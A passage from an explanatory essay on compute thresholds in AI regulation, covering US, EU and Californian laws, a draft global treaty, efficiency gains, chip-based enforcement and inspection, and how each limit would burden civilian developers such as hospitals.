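| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | 36,000 | Reports to the government |
| Same order, models trained mainly on biological data | 10²³ | 36 | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 3,600 | Notice to regulators, testing, risk reduction |
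| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ | 36,000 | Public safety information, incident reports |
| US control on model weights, 2025 (repealed) | 10²⁶ | 36,000 | Export licence |
| Draft treaty, 2025: any training | 10²² | 4 | Approval by inspectors |
| Draft treaty: further training of existing models | 10²³ | 36 | Ban |
| Draft treaty: new models | 10²⁴ | 360 | Ban |

### Reporting laws in the United States and Europe

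In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department, along with the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins, because officials feared that these models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry in the national defence, although the dangers it listed, among them biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control, could come from anyone. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

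California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). They must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

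The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Regulators cannot easily measure capabilities in advance, so the Act presumes that a model trained with more operations than this poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks it finds. These include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

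The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its threshold therefore burdens civilian developers but not purely military systems, the opposite of what an arms control rule is meant to do.

### The licence for exporting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, and the threshold would rise if somebody published a model trained with more compute. BIS wanted to keep the strongest unpublished models away from foreign armed forces and weapons programmes.

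The control affected companies that wanted to store an American model on servers abroad, perhaps because a customer's government barred patient records from leaving the country. A foreign hospital could still use the model over the internet. Few of these companies can have lost much, because BIS gave up enforcing the rule before most exporters had to comply. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on renting computing power formally removed the control. The United States now has no compute threshold for exporting models.

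### What compliance costs

There has been little time to measure compliance costs. California's law is 11 months old, the Commission's powers are four months old, and New York's law has not taken effect. The likely size of the burden depends on how much a developer spends on training.

Suppose a developer rents 36,000 H100s for three months at $2 an hour each, for a total of about $160 million. Paying 20 people a total of $8 million a year to handle safety tests and paperwork would add 5 percent to that cost. A developer that trains a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations spends about $16 million on computing, so the same team would add 50 percent. A real developer of that size would probably hire fewer people, but it could not shrink the team in proportion to its computing budget, because one model needs much the same tests as another.

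The EU can fine a model's provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30 percent of it. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, companies that adapt somebody else's model generally take on a provider's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A clinic that fine-tunes a large model on its own records will almost never come close to that share.

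### Amodei's plan for frontier companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for American legislation on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers need to slow down. Under the proposed rules, as summarised in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed private ones could block a model's release or its training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

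The plan would work like a licensing regime, but its thresholds would depend on what a model can do rather than on training compute. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a hospital or small software firm would have no duties but would still be affected by delays as a customer. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on stronger ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Customers keep their existing models in the meantime, so they wait a few weeks or months for improvements but don't lose service.

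Congress has not adopted any of this. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### Proposals for a global cap

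Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, made an early proposal for a worldwide ban on training AI models above an agreed amount of compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, worked out how governments might enforce such a ban, an approach they call a "pause button". Most of this group are independent researchers, and one works for the campaign group PauseAI.

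The main proposal is to build compute limits into the chips. A chip could stop working when a training run reached a set number of operations, or run only while its owner held a valid licence. Manufacturers could also sell chips in fixed groups that customers could not join into larger clusters. Governments would keep a registry of chips, check the identity of buyers and restrict exports. Al Ramiah and colleagues also list quotas on chip production as a possible tool. Quotas would affect people who never train a large model, since a weather service or games studio would have to compete for a smaller supply.

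The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ operations until developers could make superintelligence safely, which might take decades. It would also ban any training that added more than 10²³ operations to a model that predates the treaty.

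Developers would need approval for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be physically present, and both would have to agree in writing before training began. The developer would have to submit all its training code and data to an international technical body and use only methods on an approved list. Any set of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building open to inspection. A hospital with three ordinary eight-chip servers would exceed that limit and have to move them to such a building.

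The treaty would let people keep using existing models and would allow exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other safe uses, even above the banned compute level. The head of the technical body would grant these exceptions, but the United States or China could veto any of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies make almost any chemical for a peaceful purpose. The draft treaty instead treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so civilian developers would need permission first.

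Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think the treaty would be worth it even if the chance of extinction is only 10 percent. That judgement depends on how likely extinction is and how much a ban would reduce the risk, and experts disagree widely on both.

### Which models the limits would catch

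Companies seldom publish the training compute of their newest models, but the largest models that leading American companies trained in 2026 very probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, above every threshold in this section. Older and more specialised models show how much the lower limits would affect.

| Model | What it does | Approximate training compute | Limits it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
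| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts the shapes of proteins | 3 × 10²¹ | None |
| GPT-3 | Generates text | 3 × 10²³ | Draft treaty's approval level |
| ESM3 | Designs proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Draft treaty's ban; revoked US limit for biology |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Answers questions and writes code | 4 × 10²⁴ | Draft treaty's ban |
| gpt-oss-120B | Answers questions and writes code | 5 × 10²⁴ | Draft treaty's ban |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Answers questions and writes code | 4 × 10²⁵ | Draft treaty's ban; EU threshold |

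The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, who count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They deliberately set the ban below the best models of the time to leave a margin for progress. Laboratories could keep using AlphaFold 2 and ESM3, but a larger successor to ESM3 would need an exception or would have to stay under the limit. The ban could therefore prevent drug researchers from using such a model.

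The American and Californian threshold of 10²⁶ is a hundred times higher and affected no scientific model of this kind. The revoked order's special rule for biology would have covered ESM3, but it required only a report.

### Falling numbers: efficiency gains

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

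At the average rate, the draft treaty's ban would lose much of its effect within a few years. Four years after it took effect, developers could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would earlier have taken

10²⁴ × 3⁴ = 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the ban's threshold to a third of its level every year. After a little over four years it would reach 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about three weeks. The 16-chip limit would have to fall too, and within four years it would be below the computing power of a single RTX 4090, a gaming card.

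Scher and colleagues recognize this problem, so their treaty would also ban research on more efficient training methods. They estimate that the ban would directly affect thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. They hope to keep it narrow, but it may be the treaty's largest civilian cost, because the same research makes AI cheaper for hospitals and schools.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) give a different reply in *Part III* of a study for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They point out that new methods usually help large developers as well as small ones, so those with the most compute will probably keep the strongest models. Large developers can also use their own models to build defences against the weaker models that everyone else will soon have. On this view, governments need to follow the frontier but do not have to hold every developer below a fixed level of capability permanently.

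The reply works well for a reporting law, which gives officials early warning of new dangers, but not for a ban meant to stop anyone from ever reaching a particular capability. If a model that can design a pathogen is unacceptable, it is still unacceptable when a smaller company can train one.

### Reasoning at run time

Training compute also doesn't measure work done after training. Since late 2024, developers have built "reasoning" models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer and get much of their skill from post-training, a later stage in which the developer rewards good answers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many thresholds failed to cover reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, for example, rivalled leading American models on many tests in January 2025 with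 less than half the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

Lawmakers can fix part of this problem. California counts later training toward its threshold, and the draft treaty sets a separate limit for it. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. These measures do not cover a model that becomes more capable only because its owner lets it run longer on each question. Daley considers training compute a defensible warning sign for now, because large training runs are hard to hide, but not a permanent proxy for capability.

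Governments could also limit the compute used to run models, but this would affect many more civilians than limits on training. A hospital that will never train a model still uses this compute whenever a doctor asks a model a question. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from training dangerous models, partly because controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

### Ordinary developers under a fixed number

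Computing also gets cheaper. If the price of an operation fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $160 million today would cost about $27 million in five years and less than $5 million in ten. A threshold written for the world's largest companies would then cover a medium-sized software firm, just as the American computer limits of the 1990s came to cover personal computers.

This is Ball's main objection to thresholds based on models, because smaller firms may be unable to comply. He would instead regulate the few companies at the frontier, covering all their models and internal practices. Under his own plan, developers could choose to join government-approved private oversight bodies. Developers that met the required standard would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

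California partly follows this approach with its $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties. A revenue test spares start-ups and universities but can miss a new company with rich investors and few sales. The simplest alternative is to raise the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. That has little downside for governments that only want reports about the newest models, but it would weaken a ban, which has to become stricter as efficiency improves. The laws in force can therefore become easier on ordinary developers over time, while a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would become harder on them.

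### Chips that enforce agreed limits

One way to protect civilian users is to have the hardware enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie describe an AI chip with a second, smaller processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done without showing them the data, and could stop the chip from breaking an agreed rule, such as a limit on training. A drug company could then train its models on such chips without inspectors on site, and a hospital running a permitted model would notice no difference.

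The rules could be the same for everyone, or a government could have the power to switch off particular chips. Uniform rules are safer for civilians. A hospital with chips that another country could disable in a dispute would be worse off than one that needed an export licence, because it could lose equipment it already had.

Rival governments would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could build its own security processor, with the chip shutting down if their outputs did not match. They would also test a random sample of finished chips. If one chip in every thousand went for testing and a saboteur had altered 1,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be

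1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Nobody has yet shown that chip monitoring could enforce a compute limit against a determined state. Engineers have built some of the parts, including open-source security chips, but Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough for a treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues say some of their hardware tools are not ready to use. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, call many of the tools they survey hypothetical and speculative. They also warn that a government could use chip monitoring to spy on legitimate users.

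### Inspection that reveals only compliance

If the chips cannot enforce a limit, inspectors have to check compliance, and they may learn unrelated information. Daley looks at an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. This would burden civilians far less than a cap, because developers could keep training as long as they declared it.

Daley's main example is the negotiation before the 1963 test ban. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides needed inspections because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. They never agreed, and the treaty left out underground tests. Daley concludes that a government's demand for certainty is a political choice, and that opponents of a treaty can always describe some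 way of cheating that inspectors might miss.

Better technology does not necessarily solve this. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying releases less data, so the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the first government's fear. AI makes the loop worse, because an analyst with a good model can work out a laboratory's schedule from a series of harmless-looking reports. A company that trained medical models could reasonably worry that foreign inspectors would pass its methods to competitors.

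Daley wants monitoring that would reveal only whether a run complied and would let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of information beyond compliance in six limited verification tasks. Daley cautions that this does not show that a whole treaty system would work against a state trying to defeat it. He recommends joint technical trials before negotiations harden, but notes that similar work on the comprehensive test ban took two decades. AI developers would have changed their methods many times by then.

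### Consumer exemptions

Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably leave gaming cards out of an agreement, because home computers are too scattered to train a very powerful model together and intelligence agencies would notice anyone buying the cards in bulk. The main gap is that criminals could use a few cards to adapt or run models. Aarne and Petrie consider this tolerable if developers keep the weights of dangerous models secure, but many developers publish their weights, so the exemption would be riskier in practice.

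The draft treaty has a similar exemption for up to 16 H100s' worth of chips, on the grounds that individuals rarely own more. It also covers hardware that people can repurpose for AI. The limit equals a TPP of 253,184, and an RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, so 48 of them in one building would exceed it. An animation studio could easily own that many. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies from a TPP of 12 million, about 47 times the treaty's limit.

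### Shared benefits

Treaties can also offer civilian users benefits in return for limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering access to computing for permitted uses to encourage countries to join their proposed treaty.

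Critics argue that such clubs deepen the divide between countries with advanced technology and the rest, and the record of earlier promises partly supports them. No country ever received a nuclear explosion under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran still complains about chemical exports under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI offers a better starting point than nuclear explosives, because useful services already exist and a provider can deliver them over the internet without handing over chips or weights. But a country that depends on a foreign service can lose it, so the promise would help its hospitals only as long as the provider remained reliable.

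### Scheduled revision

Defenders of thresholds accept that the numbers will need to change. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts meet regularly and lower the limit when a developer matches an earlier model's performance with less compute. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

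Thresholds are harder to revise internationally. Aarne and Petrie note that a country able to make its own chips could ignore a new limit, so governments would have to renegotiate continually. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If one of them wanted a higher limit so that researchers could train a larger medical model, the other could block the change.
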